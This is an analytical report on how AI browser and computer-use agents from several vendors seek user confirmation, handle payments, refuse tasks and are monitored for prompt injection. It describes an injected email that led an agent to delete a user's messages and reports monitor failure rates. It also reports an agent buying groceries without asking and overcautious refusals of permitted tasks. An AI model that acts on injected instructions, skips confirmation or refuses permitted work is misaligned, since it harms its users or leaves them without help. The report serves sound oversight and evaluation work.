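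When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, it complained that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Business Standard reports that Meta disputes the security concerns and says Muse can't see the passwords it keeps in secure storage. Both descriptions could be partly true, since a system can store a password without letting the model read it. Amazon can't check from outside how Meta stores passwords.

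More limited access might satisfy both sides. In July 2026, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols, published a draft that would let users give an agent limited permissions for an online service without giving it their password. According to Business Standard, the draft also covers withdrawing those permissions and recording what the agent does. A user could then perhaps let an agent read utility bills but not change the payment details, whereas an ordinary session usually allows both.

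#### When the user can't take over

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test from the day after OpenAI introduced sign-in. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Security measures on some websites stopped him from logging in. At other times, ChatGPT asked him to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear.

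He had more success on an iPhone. He used the form to sign in to a site that needed only a username and password. Apple's affiliate dashboard, where publishers track their commissions, also required a CAPTCHA. He took over and passed it after several challenges, and the agent then collected and analysed the data he wanted. The cloud browser stayed signed in to both sites, so he could use them from the Mac too.

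One reviewer's experience on the first full day isn't enough to establish how often takeover fails now, and OpenAI may have fixed these faults since. But the test shows a weakness in any design that relies on takeover: if the agent can't continue and the takeover screen is frozen, the user can't complete the step in the remote browser. That is an annoyance for a routine report, but it could be more serious if the agent had already cancelled a booking and needed the user to sign in to make the replacement.

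### Steps an agent must refuse

Users are left with the most work when the agent refuses a task, because it doesn't offer to continue once they have finished. Vendors have the agent refuse where they think a confirmation prompt would be too weak a safeguard even with an attentive user, or where they don't yet trust the agent.

OpenAI had Operator refuse stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. In a test on artificially generated requests, it refused 94 per cent of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. For the other 6 per cent, the user would have depended on other safeguards, such as a confirmation prompt. Operator also missed about 8 per cent of the confirmations it should have requested. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about five in 1,000 of the tasks it should refuse (0.06 × 0.08) would get neither a refusal nor a prompt. The true figure is likely to be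 higher, because one misreading could cause both failures.

Operator's caution also made it less useful. OpenAI had tuned it to refuse readily. In OpenAI's test on a standard set of ChatGPT requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o, its underlying model. The test used chatbot requests, so it doesn't measure how often Operator refused everyday tasks, but some users must have done tasks themselves that the agent could have done safely.

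Anthropic's restrictions for Claude in Chrome cover more everyday tasks. As of August 2026, Anthropic prohibits Claude from the following, whatever permissions the user has given:

- making purchases, financial transactions or investment trades
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- permanently deleting emails, files or messages
- downloading files from untrusted sources
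- modifying system files
- giving investment or financial advice
- carrying out instructions found in emails or web content

Some less drastic steps, including changing permission settings and entering potentially sensitive information, need only the user's explicit permission. It isn't always obvious which group a step belongs to. A passport number on an airline's form presumably counts as identity data, so the user has to type it, but the agent may be able to enter a home address with permission.

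Several of these rules would have helped in Anthropic's 2025 test, in which an email tricked the agent into deleting the user's messages. Claude may no longer delete emails permanently, even at the user's request, so a user with thousands of old newsletters has to empty the trash themselves. This is a minor inconvenience compared with losing an inbox. The ban on following instructions from emails is harder to apply, because a model tricked by a prompt injection won't detect that it is breaking the rule. The ban on deletion is more robust because it applies no matter who appears to have given the instruction.

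A refusal can also come from the design of the software. The Mac app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate other programs on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* (June 2026), Codex can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. On a Mac, such prompts control which programs may record the screen or operate other programs, and the user has to grant Codex both permissions before it can work. If Codex could approve the prompts, it could give itself further access without the user's consent. Codex also can't automate terminal programs or its own app, because that could bypass OpenAI's security policies.

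A task can therefore stop at a password box that only a person may fill in. Someone who asks Codex to test a new program overnight may find in the morning that it never finished the installation. OpenAI also advises users to avoid tasks that involve secrets unless they are present to approve each step, and to stay present while Codex changes payment or credential settings. Codex isn't barred from these tasks, so the protection depends on users following the advice.

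### Buying a pair of shoes

OpenAI's policy for Operator uses buying a pair of shoes as an example. The table compares how that purchase would end in five products.

| Product and date | Who completes the payment | What this protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | The agent, after the user confirms | The user can refuse the wrong order | The model has to remember to ask |
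| Gemini in Chrome auto browse, 26 August 2026 | The user, if Gemini asks for a takeover | The user sees the shop's own checkout page | The user has to come back for the last step |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | The user | A tricked agent should not be able to spend money | The user does the whole checkout |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | The agent, after a face or fingerprint check | The card number; the agent can't approve its own payment | Shops may block or decline the order |
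| Muse, September and October 2026 | The agent, after the user approves the amount | The card number; a one-time card covers only the approved purchase | Amazon and some other companies refuse agents |

With Operator, the user would have answered yes to a question in the chat and left the last click to the agent. If the shop had no saved card, the user would also have taken over to type the card number. A saved card made the purchase easier but removed this second point at which the user had to step in, as happened to the columnist whose Operator bought eggs without asking.

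Gemini may hand over the checkout page with the shoes in the cart. The user can then read the size, delivery charge and total on the shop's own page instead of depending on the agent's summary, but still has to know what to look for.

Claude can search for shoes and compare prices, but the user has to pay and, if the shop requires an account, create one. Claude works in the user's own browser, so the shop's page is already open when the user takes over. This division suits someone who wants help choosing shoes, but it would frustrate someone who hoped to reorder the same pair with one sentence.

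#### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a different arrangement, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, in which the agent pays without seeing the card details and every purchase requires a security check. The user adds a card once and can then ask the agent, called a Dot, to buy something such as shoes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card before approving the purchase. Approval requires a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check.

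The payment network issues a token only after that. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The shop charges the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number, so a thief who broke into the shop's records wouldn't find it. However, Financial Express reports that the Dot automatically shares the user's delivery address and contact details with the shop.

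The check also protects the user if the model fails to recognise an order button. Operator could then buy without asking, but a Dot can't pay through the Wallet because it needs a fingerprint to get a token. This protection covers only Wallet payments. If the user has signed the agent in to a shop that has a card on file, the agent might still be able to buy with that card, and the user would again depend on the model to ask.

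A fingerprint shows that the user was present, but not that they read the order. People unlock their phones the same way many times a day, so they could approve an order for the wrong size almost by reflex. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. If the shop charged for something else, the user could cite that record in a dispute.

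The Wallet's main drawback is that shops may mistake a user's agent for an abusive bot. Many shops have built defences against automated checkouts, which people use to buy up concert tickets or scarce trainers. Help Net Security reports that some sites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. OpenAI therefore cautions that an approved payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order, and tells users to check the retailer's confirmation.

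OpenAI's earlier product, Instant Checkout, bypassed the browser. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT sent the order details directly to the merchant's systems, and the merchant accepted or declined the order and took the payment. This left no checkout page for an agent to misread, but each merchant had to connect its systems first. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (September 2026) calls Instant Checkout "shuttered" and cites it as evidence that signing up merchants doesn't make people buy through an agent.

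#### Muse's one-time card

Meta's Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe. The user connects a Link account and approves the amount of each purchase in the conversation with Muse, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). More than one million businesses accept Link, and Muse can use the user's saved payment method there. For purchases at other businesses, Stripe issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the original card details.

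A one-time card could prevent some errors that a prompt can't. Operator had quoted the egg buyer a total almost $12 too low. If he had approved that total on a card limited to the same amount, the shop's larger charge should have failed, even though both he and the agent had the wrong figure. Exame doesn't explain how strictly Stripe enforces the limit, and Stripe may allow a margin because some shops add tax or delivery at the end. The card wouldn't prevent errors that leave the price unchanged, such as ordering shoes in the wrong colour.

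The Muse purchase may also be easier to undo. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* lists protections from Link that include cover for lost or damaged items and free returns on eligible purchases. Wallet users keep their own card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item. Free returns would be more useful if an agent ordered shoes in the wrong size, because the shoes aren't defective and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

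Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) likens the Wallet's security check to how Muse works. Both require approval before each payment, but Exame describes Muse users approving in the chat and doesn't mention a face or fingerprint scan. If a chat reply is enough, someone who picks up the user's unlocked phone might be able to approve a purchase.

Muse also depends on sellers' cooperation. Amazon has blocked it, and Engadget names Delta and United Airlines among the companies that ban purchases by agents. Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta's Muse Checkout Ecosystem* reports that PayPal and Shopify have opened their checkouts to Muse, so a user may be able to buy shoes from a small shop that uses Shopify but not from Amazon. Stripe says agents' purchases through Link grew 38-fold in the month before 29 September 2026, but it didn't publish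 their number or value. Muse launched during that month, and the growth could have been from a very low starting point.

Both wallets currently require the user to approve every purchase, and both companies plan to relax this. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users will later be able to approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a product category or a period of time. Stripe lists a similar budget control for Link as a future feature, according to Exame. With such a budget, an agent could replace a user's worn-out running shoes without asking, but if it bought the wrong pair, the user would not find out until the shoes arrived.

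## How much continuous supervision products assume

Confirmation prompts and takeovers involve the user only at certain moments. In between, the agent may spend minutes or hours reading pages and filling in forms. During some of that work, OpenAI's earlier agents required the user to stay on the page and paused if the user left. Other products come only with a request to keep watching, usually in a help article the user may never open.

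### Watch mode

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator in January 2025, for websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual. OpenAI gave the example of email, where the agent might accidentally share sensitive information. On these sites, Operator paused and displayed a warning when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task after returning.

Suppose a user had asked Operator to answer three emails. If the user switched to another tab while Operator was writing the second reply, watch mode would pause the work until they came back. Operator was also supposed to ask before sending each reply, but that prompt came only after it had finished the draft. A user who stayed on the page could notice problems before then, such as Operator opening the wrong message or copying a private phone number into the text. But watch mode didn't hold each step for approval,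 so the user had to spot the mistake and stop the agent in time.

OpenAI didn't specify how Operator measured activity or how long a user could be inactive before it paused. Mouse movements or an open page can show that somebody is at the computer, but a user could scroll now and then during a phone call without following the agent's work.

Watch mode was also a defence against prompt injection. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model. The attacks worked on the finished model in 23 per cent of scenarios, or about seven, compared with 62 per cent for a model without safeguards and 47 per cent for one with only written instructions. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered one truly concerning. A separate monitor caught that attack, which also occurred on a site where watch mode required the user to be present. The test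 didn't include users, so it can't show whether a user would have noticed the attack.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it kept watch mode, which requires the user to stay and supervise, for high-risk sites such as email. ChatGPT agent, released that July, extended the requirement. According to OpenAI, watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. If the agent read the user's email and then went to a shopping site, the user had to keep watching. This makes sense because an agent that has read private messages can reveal their contents on any site it visits later.

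OpenAI may still have wanted a person there because the model did not reliably resist attacks. In one set of tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67 per cent of attacks designed to make it look up private information and then leak it, compared with 75 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. These scores exclude the monitors and confirmations that also protected users.

OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against prompt injections, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users. Its value against harmful requests isn't obvious, since a user who wants the harm has no reason to stop it. Perhaps it helped because somebody had to sit through each task, which would make large-scale abuse harder.

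The rule covered only the visual browser. ChatGPT agent also had a text-based browser and could read apps such as Gmail through connectors, which link directly to a user's accounts. As OpenAI described watch mode, summarising an inbox through a connector would not have triggered it, so users could leave while the agent did this. OpenAI explained at launch that the agent needed the user to sign in through the visual browser before it could act on the account, for example by replying to a message. Users therefore had to stay while the agent used the mailbox there.

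In June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* described a similar pause in the Atlas browser, where the agent would stop on specific sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. In an ordinary Atlas session, the user might already be signed in to the bank, so the pause could bring them back to the screen when no login page did. OpenAI retired Atlas two months later and moved its browser into the ChatGPT desktop app, as TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) reported.

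ChatGPT Work doesn't appear to have kept watch mode. The term is absent from OpenAI's cloud browser instructions of 28 November 2026 and from *Using your computer and browser*, its August 2026 guide to using ChatGPT with desktop apps, the built-in browser and Chrome. Watch mode also conflicts with how the cloud browser works. ChatGPT agent paused if the user left the conversation while it was signed in to a bank, but the cloud browser continues after the user has left, and OpenAI offers it for signed-in work too. OpenAI may still pause the agent on particular sites without documenting it, but a general rule that someone must watch signed-in work would defeat the purpose of the product.

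In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit watch mode as its other safeguards improved and as it learned from use. It hasn't identified a replacement for watch mode in the ChatGPT Work instructions. Two newer safeguards are the model that checks login pages for phishing and the default request for approval before each new website. Both act before the agent starts work inside an account, so neither lets the user see what the agent does there.

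Old documentation could mislead users about this. In September 2026, OpenAI's help article on ChatGPT agent still described watch mode, below a notice that the product was no longer available. Someone who found the article through a search and skipped the notice could expect ChatGPT Work to pause when they looked away from their bank account.

### Pauses for suspected attacks

Operator's prompt-injection monitor could pause the agent even while the user was watching. In May 2025, OpenAI called this monitor the primary layer of defence against prompt injection. It didn't depend on the user noticing an attack, but after a pause the user presumably had to judge whether an attack was really happening.

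The monitor missed one of the 77 attempted attacks in OpenAI's test, a borderline example that didn't work on Operator. OpenAI reported 99 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision (the share of alarms that were correct). With 76 correct alarms, that precision implies about 84 alarms in total, about eight of them false.

The monitor's 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens amount to a rate of about 0.34 per cent. That is low for a single screen, but a task can involve many screens. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause in 100 screens is

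1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^100 ≈ 0.29,

or about 29 per cent.

False alarms probably aren't independent. If something harmless on a page sets off the monitor, such as an article that quotes an injected instruction, it will probably do so again when the agent scrolls down. With the same overall rate, the false alarms would then fall in fewer tasks, so the chance of a given task having at least one needless pause would be below 29 per cent.

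The 90 per cent precision also wouldn't hold in everyday use, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, a million screens would include 100 attacks. The monitor would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag about 3,360 harmless screens. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, and a user might see dozens of false alarms before a real attack. This attack rate is only an illustration, but precision would fall in the same way for any rare attack.

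OpenAI tuned the monitor to favour recall, accepting some needless pauses to miss fewer attacks. This is a reasonable choice if the user is watching, because a false alarm delays the task by a few seconds. If the user has left for the evening, the same alarm could hold it up until morning.

ChatGPT agent had several automated monitors and filters for different kinds of prompt injection. OpenAI said it could update them quickly when it learned of new attacks, but its description didn't include a false-alarm rate.

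### What vendors ask users to watch

Google emphasizes monitoring more than OpenAI does. As of 26 August 2026, Google tells users of auto browse in Chrome that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect against risk, and that Gemini's safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". It gives users of Gemini Agent almost the same advice, with "active supervision" in place of "monitoring". Google doesn't describe any pause that would enforce this supervision if the user looked away.

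OpenAI advises people using Codex on the Mac to "stay present for sensitive flows" (June 2026). Many of OpenAI's examples involve settings, because Codex can change settings throughout the computer.

| Product and date | When users should be present or especially watchful | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome auto browse, 26 August 2026 | Important tasks; sites signed in with sensitive financial, legal or medical information; anything where a mistake could be a problem; connected apps in the same chat | Gemini does something the user doesn't like |
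| Gemini Agent, 11 March 2026 | Important tasks; sites signed in with sensitive access or information; anything where a mistake could be a problem; connected apps | Gemini does something the user doesn't like |
| Codex computer use, June 2026 | Account, security, privacy, network, payment or credential settings; tasks that require secrets | Codex starts interacting with the wrong window |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, 28 November 2026 | No set times; users should check addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots and confirmation requests | ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information |

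Google's condition about mistakes applies to almost any task a person would give an agent. Even a mistake in a grocery order can matter if someone in the household has an allergy. Google also asks users to be "extra" watchful in these cases, so it apparently expects some watching during every task. A user who fully followed this advice would click much less but save little time.

OpenAI's list for Codex is narrower and easier to apply, but users have to know in advance where a task will lead. Someone who asks Codex to find out why an app won't connect may not expect it to open the network settings ten minutes later, when they might be working in another window or away from the computer. Codex may ask for permission before a sensitive or disruptive action, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it will do so every time.

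Some of the advice reduces how much users have to watch. OpenAI tells users to give Codex one clear app or task at a time and to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task needs them. It also told ChatGPT agent users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." A narrow request makes mistakes easier to recognise, because any action outside it is suspicious. When the user has asked for everything, it is not obvious when the agent has gone too far.

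How easily a user can watch also depends on the product. OpenAI says the user and ChatGPT see the same page in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser. Auto browse marks its tab with an icon, and the user can switch to that tab from the chat. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user follows progress in the conversation and may have only screenshots to check. The user can ask for a link to the live browser, but OpenAI provides it so that the user can take control, and it isn't clear whether the user can open it just to watch.

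### Features that let the user leave

The same vendors also advertise features that are useful mainly to users who aren't watching. ChatGPT agent sent a phone notification when a task was done. OpenAI suggests giving Codex a task in the background "while you keep working elsewhere", and having it use a different browser so that the user can keep using their own. On the same page, OpenAI tells users to stay present for sensitive work.

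Tasks have also become longer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT Work could work on a project for hours. A person might watch an agent for five minutes, but few would watch one for an afternoon, so longer tasks make supervision less likely even if the vendor's advice stays the same.

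#### Scheduled tasks

With ChatGPT agent, users could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's example was a report of business figures every Monday morning. A scheduled task that opened the user's mailbox in the visual browser would presumably have paused under watch mode until someone was watching, making it much less useful. According to Ars Technica, ChatGPT Work can also start a task in response to an event, so the user might not know when it will run. OpenAI says users can monitor these tasks from a phone and that ChatGPT will wait for them to approve important actions.

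As of 11 March 2026, Google warns Gemini Agent users that if a scheduled action runs while they are offline, they may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task. It advises them not to schedule anything important or sensitive. Some tasks in the live web browser may still require confirmation, but users can't count on being asked to confirm every scheduled task.

One of Google's examples on that page is hard to reconcile with this advice. It suggests asking Gemini to summarise unread emails every morning at seven, create follow-up tasks and archive the unimportant emails. This task uses a connected app, which Google lists as a reason to be extra watchful, and it runs at an hour when many people are asleep. If Gemini archives an email from the user's doctor by mistake, the user will probably look at the summary first, and the summary may leave out emails classified as unimportant.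 The user can recover the archived email, but only after learning that it is missing.

#### Several tasks at once

Both companies have let users run more than one task at the same time. Google's help page for auto browse doesn't list the exact number, but Google limits AI Pro subscribers to 20 requests a day and AI Ultra subscribers to 200 (26 August 2026). If each task took three minutes, watching 200 of them one after another would take ten hours. Few users will reach that limit, but using the full Ultra allowance would be impractical for anyone who follows Google's advice to monitor every task.

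Watching several tasks at once is also harder than watching one, because the user can read only one tab closely at a time and an agent in another tab could complete and submit a form in the meantime. Chrome's notifications don't solve this, because Gemini may not have detected the mistake that most urgently needs the user's attention.

#### Gemini Spark's change of browser

Gemini Spark might move a task to a remote browser when the user closes the laptop, so a user who closes the lid to end the task may only stop watching it. Google describes the remote browser as new and separate from the user's local browser, so Spark should have access to fewer accounts there. A task that needs only public pages could run to the end without a sign-in, stopping only if it reaches an action that Gemini asks the user to confirm.

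### When nobody answers

If an agent needs a response from a user who is away, it can wait, end the task or continue without one. Vendors describe waiting and ending the task more clearly than continuing without a response.

ChatGPT's cloud browser (28 November 2026) waits for the user, and Spark's remote browser (26 August 2026) does the same at a sign-in page. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's instructions give a time limit, so a user can't tell from them whether a task that paused on Friday will still be waiting on Monday.

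Waiting for the user is usually safe, but the situation can change before they answer. Suppose the agent finds a restaurant table and pauses for confirmation while the user is on a plane. By the time the user answers, the table may be taken, or the website may have logged the agent out. A careful agent would check the page again before booking. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent didn't always resume successfully after a takeover, and that it might have to set up the run again or ask the user a second time. A user who answered once and left could return to find the task still paused.

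In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser paused when it needed confirmation but ended the task when it reached a sign-in page. A user who had stepped away could therefore return to either a paused task or an ended one. Ending the task avoids leaving a half-finished session open for days, but the user then has to start again or do the remaining steps by hand.

#### Continuing without an answer

The AI Agent Index rates the autonomy of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent from L2 to L4 on the index's own scale, which differs from the similarly labeled SAE levels for cars. It assigns L2 because the user and the agent can pass control back and forth, L3 because the agent can seek the user's feedback, and L4 because the agent could sometimes proceed without that feedback.

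OpenAI's descriptions don't confirm that the agent proceeded without an answer. The help article stated that ChatGPT agent would pause for clarification or confirmation when needed, and the launch post described the agent asking for additional details without explaining what happened if the user didn't provide them. The index and OpenAI could both be right if the agent treated some of its questions as optional. It might have asked whether the user preferred a window seat, received no reply and searched for any seat. The index cites a source for its claim but doesn't specify how often this happened or with what kinds of question.

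The agent still needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart, but a wrong guess about an optional question could affect what the user was asked to approve. If the agent asked which of two addresses to use and then chose the wrong one itself, the user would have to catch the error at the final prompt.

Google's scheduled tasks can also continue without the user, but here Gemini may never have asked a question, so it wouldn't be waiting for an answer. Pausing for an answer protects the user only at steps where the agent asks for one.

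### How the products compare with the SAE levels

The SAE levels for cars help to separate these duties. At Level 2 a person supervises throughout, at Level 3 they respond when the system alerts them, and at Level 4 they don't have to do either. The table gives the closest level for each mode, although none of these vendors uses the SAE levels for its agent.

| Product and mode | What the user has to do | Closest SAE level |
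|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent in watch mode, 2025 | Stay on the page or in the conversation and catch mistakes | 2 |
| Atlas on sensitive sites, June 2026 | Watch the agent's actions | 2 |
| ChatGPT agent outside watch mode, 2025 | Answer prompts; OpenAI also advised monitoring | 3 in operation, 2 in the instructions |
| Auto browse in the local browser, 26 August 2026 | Answer prompts and take over when asked; Google also advises monitoring | 3 in operation, 2 in the instructions |
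| Gemini Spark in the remote browser, 26 August 2026 | Sign in if the task stops; Google's advice to monitor still applies | 3 in operation, 2 in the instructions |
| Gemini Agent, scheduled task, 11 March 2026 | Possibly nothing during the run | Resembles 4, but without its assurance of safety |
| Codex in the background, June 2026 | Answer permission prompts; stay present for sensitive settings | 3, or 2 for sensitive settings |
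| ChatGPT cloud browser, 28 November 2026 | Return when the task pauses; check the result | Between 3 and 4 |

Anthropic's computer use tool has no fixed place in this table, because the developer decides whether a person has to watch or approve anything. Meta's Muse works on a remote computer and asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase, so it probably belongs near ChatGPT's cloud browser.

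Auto browse fits two levels at once. Chrome notifies users when they need to act, so they can do something else until then, as at Level 3. But Google also warns that Gemini may buy something without permission and tells users to monitor it, as at Level 2. A driver at Level 3 may stop supervising because the carmaker has designed the system to recognise when it needs help. Google doesn't claim that Gemini can recognise this reliably, so a user who relies on the notifications is using a Level 2 product as if it were Level 3.

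ChatGPT's cloud browser has a similar conflict. OpenAI tells users that a task can continue after they turn off their phone, but also that they should stop it if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, which they can't do with their phone off. Checking the result later is enough for a comparison of flight prices, but it helps less if the agent has already sent their details to the wrong company.

#### Where the comparison fails

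Unlike a moving car, a browser agent can often wait overnight for an answer. This makes the user's absence less dangerous and explains why the cloud browser comes close to Level 4 when it pauses. Some online tasks have deadlines, such as buying a ticket that a website holds for ten minutes, but the vendors don't set a standard time limit for users to answer.

A car's automation at Levels 3 and 4 also works only under set conditions, such as on certain types of road. Browser agent vendors don't define comparable conditions under which they accept that the user can stop watching. OpenAI's Watch mode came closest, because it required a person to watch only on sensitive websites. But OpenAI gave only examples of these sites, so a customer of a small credit union couldn't check in advance whether its website counted. Google also sets a boundary by advising against scheduling sensitive tasks, but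 the user has to decide which tasks are sensitive and avoid scheduling them.

A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling over, but when an agent pauses, its earlier actions still have effects. If an agent has moved half of a team's meetings to Thursday and then pauses to ask a question, the calendar will be wrong for everyone until the user comes back.

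## Standing permissions and automatic review

Each pause for approval holds up the task until the user answers, so vendors use two methods to reduce pauses. With a standing permission, the user approves once and the agent can take later actions without a new prompt. With automatic review, a model decides in the user's place whether to allow an action, block it, or refer it to the user. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, offers both, and its newer side panel has used automatic review by default since August 2026.

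### Four scopes of approval

Suppose a shop owner wants Claude to collect last month's invoices from three suppliers' websites and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. She could approve each action separately, such as downloading one invoice. She would know exactly what she was allowing but might have to answer dozens of requests.

She could instead approve a plan, an option Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date to 24 November 2025. Claude lists the websites it wants to use and the steps it will follow, and once she agrees, it works on its own within those limits. She reads one page instead of answering most of the prompts. If one supplier has moved its invoices to a website that isn't in the plan, Claude has to ask her again.

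A permission for a whole site or app isn't tied to a task, and it lasts until the user removes it. If the user always allows Claude on a supplier's website, Claude can collect invoices there today and might also cancel an order next spring. A plan for collecting invoices would not have covered the cancellation.

A user who approves everything in advance gets no prompts, but she has to trust every page the agent may open, including pages with text written by strangers.

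### Claude in Chrome's three modes

As of 30 August 2026, Anthropic lets users choose among three modes from a menu in the chat box: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals".

"Manually approve" works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the classic panel, the user approves a plan or clicks "Make changes" to reject it. Claude still asks before it departs from the plan or takes a sensitive step, such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. There, Claude asks before each action instead of presenting a plan, though it may also ask a question or two. The user can answer each request with "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". A user who chose manual mode to see every step may stop seeing most of them after clicking "Allow all for this website" once.

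In "Automatically approve", Claude works without asking at every step. A classifier reviews Claude's actions, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (26 August 2026), although Anthropic's guide describes Claude as reviewing them itself. Before Claude opens a new website or types into a page, for example, the classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Other small models, which Anthropic calls probes, scan web pages and emails for prompt injections and warn Claude when they find something suspicious.

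After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking for permission at each step. Anthropic doesn't say how many blocks trigger this change in Chrome. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses the same mechanism and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Chrome has a similar limit, a user who left a task running could come back to find it paused at the first of many permission prompts.

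Anthropic's documents differ on how much the classifier checks. The permissions guide says it reviews every action. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* (12 August 2026) describes a check before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form or sending a message. The difference could affect privacy, because some websites receive text as the user types it, before anyone submits it.

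In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask for permission, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic tells users to choose this mode only if they completely trust every action, file, app and connector in the task.

### From an approved plan to automatic approval

Manual approval used to be called "Ask before acting", and from November 2025 it could mean approving a plan. On 2 August 2026, Anthropic's guide used the new names but still described "Manually approve" as approving a plan, and it named no default mode. By 12 August, the side panel had become a Cowork session for Max and Team subscribers. By 25 August, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* stated that the side panel starts in "Automatically approve". The new default therefore entered Anthropic's documentation between 2 and 25 August, and Anthropic announced automatic approval to all paying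 users on 26 August.

Anthropic developed automatic review for programmers and first released it in Claude Code, as a research preview, on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, including for people who use the apps for tasks such as sorting email.

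This change removed plan approval from the Cowork panel, even for users who switch to manual approval. People may read plans more carefully than other requests. In Claude Code, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though this may also be because plans are wrong more often. As of 5 September, Cowork users could get plans back by returning to the classic panel through the three-dot menu.

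### What still applies in "Skip all approvals"

Anthropic's guide describes the skip mode in ways that are hard to reconcile. It says that Claude doesn't pause to ask and that nothing checks its actions. It also lists steps that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, such as changing permission settings, and others that Claude may never take, such as making purchases. Claude can't get explicit permission without pausing to ask, and it isn't clear what enforces the prohibitions if nothing checks its actions.

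Anthropic may mean only that the automatic reviewer is off in the skip mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (21 November 2026) supports this reading, since it describes action screening as part of "Automatically approve" and lists confirmations for high-risk actions as a separate safeguard. Claude's training could also keep it from prohibited actions without any outside check. Anthropic is clearer about Claude Code, where a rule that forbids an action still blocks it in the mode that bypasses approvals, according to *Permission modes*. But *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also states that a classifier checks every action in Chrome before it runs, with no exception for the skip mode. Neither document settles whether a user in that mode will get a prompt.

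In August, Anthropic prohibited Claude in Chrome from permanently deleting emails or files. In the 12 November 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic allows permanent deletion with the user's explicit permission. A user who asks Claude to tidy a mailbox in the skip mode now depends on a permission prompt that may not appear, according to Anthropic's description of the mode, so it would be safer to assume that it won't.

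The sources also disagree about purchases. The November guide still prohibits them, while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* product page, as of 26 November, tells users that purchases "wait for you".

### Why approving a site is not approving an action

In ChatGPT's cloud browser, standing permissions apply to websites, and as of 28 November 2026 OpenAI offers three settings. With "Always ask", the default, the user decides on every request for a new website. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" permits every website, and OpenAI recommends against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting, so someone who uses "Always allow" can still block the agent from a bank's website.

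OpenAI's "Auto approve" checks much less than Anthropic's "Automatically approve", despite the similar name. An address that identifies a page as part of a well-known email service doesn't reveal whether a stranger has sent the user a message with an injected instruction, or whether the agent is about to reply to the wrong person.

OpenAI keeps permission for a website separate from approval of consequential actions. If a user allows an electricity company's website so that ChatGPT can compare tariffs, ChatGPT should still ask before switching the user to a new one. Users decide whether to allow a site based on who runs it and what they keep there. To approve the switch, they need to know the new price and contract length, which the agent hasn't yet found when they allow the site.

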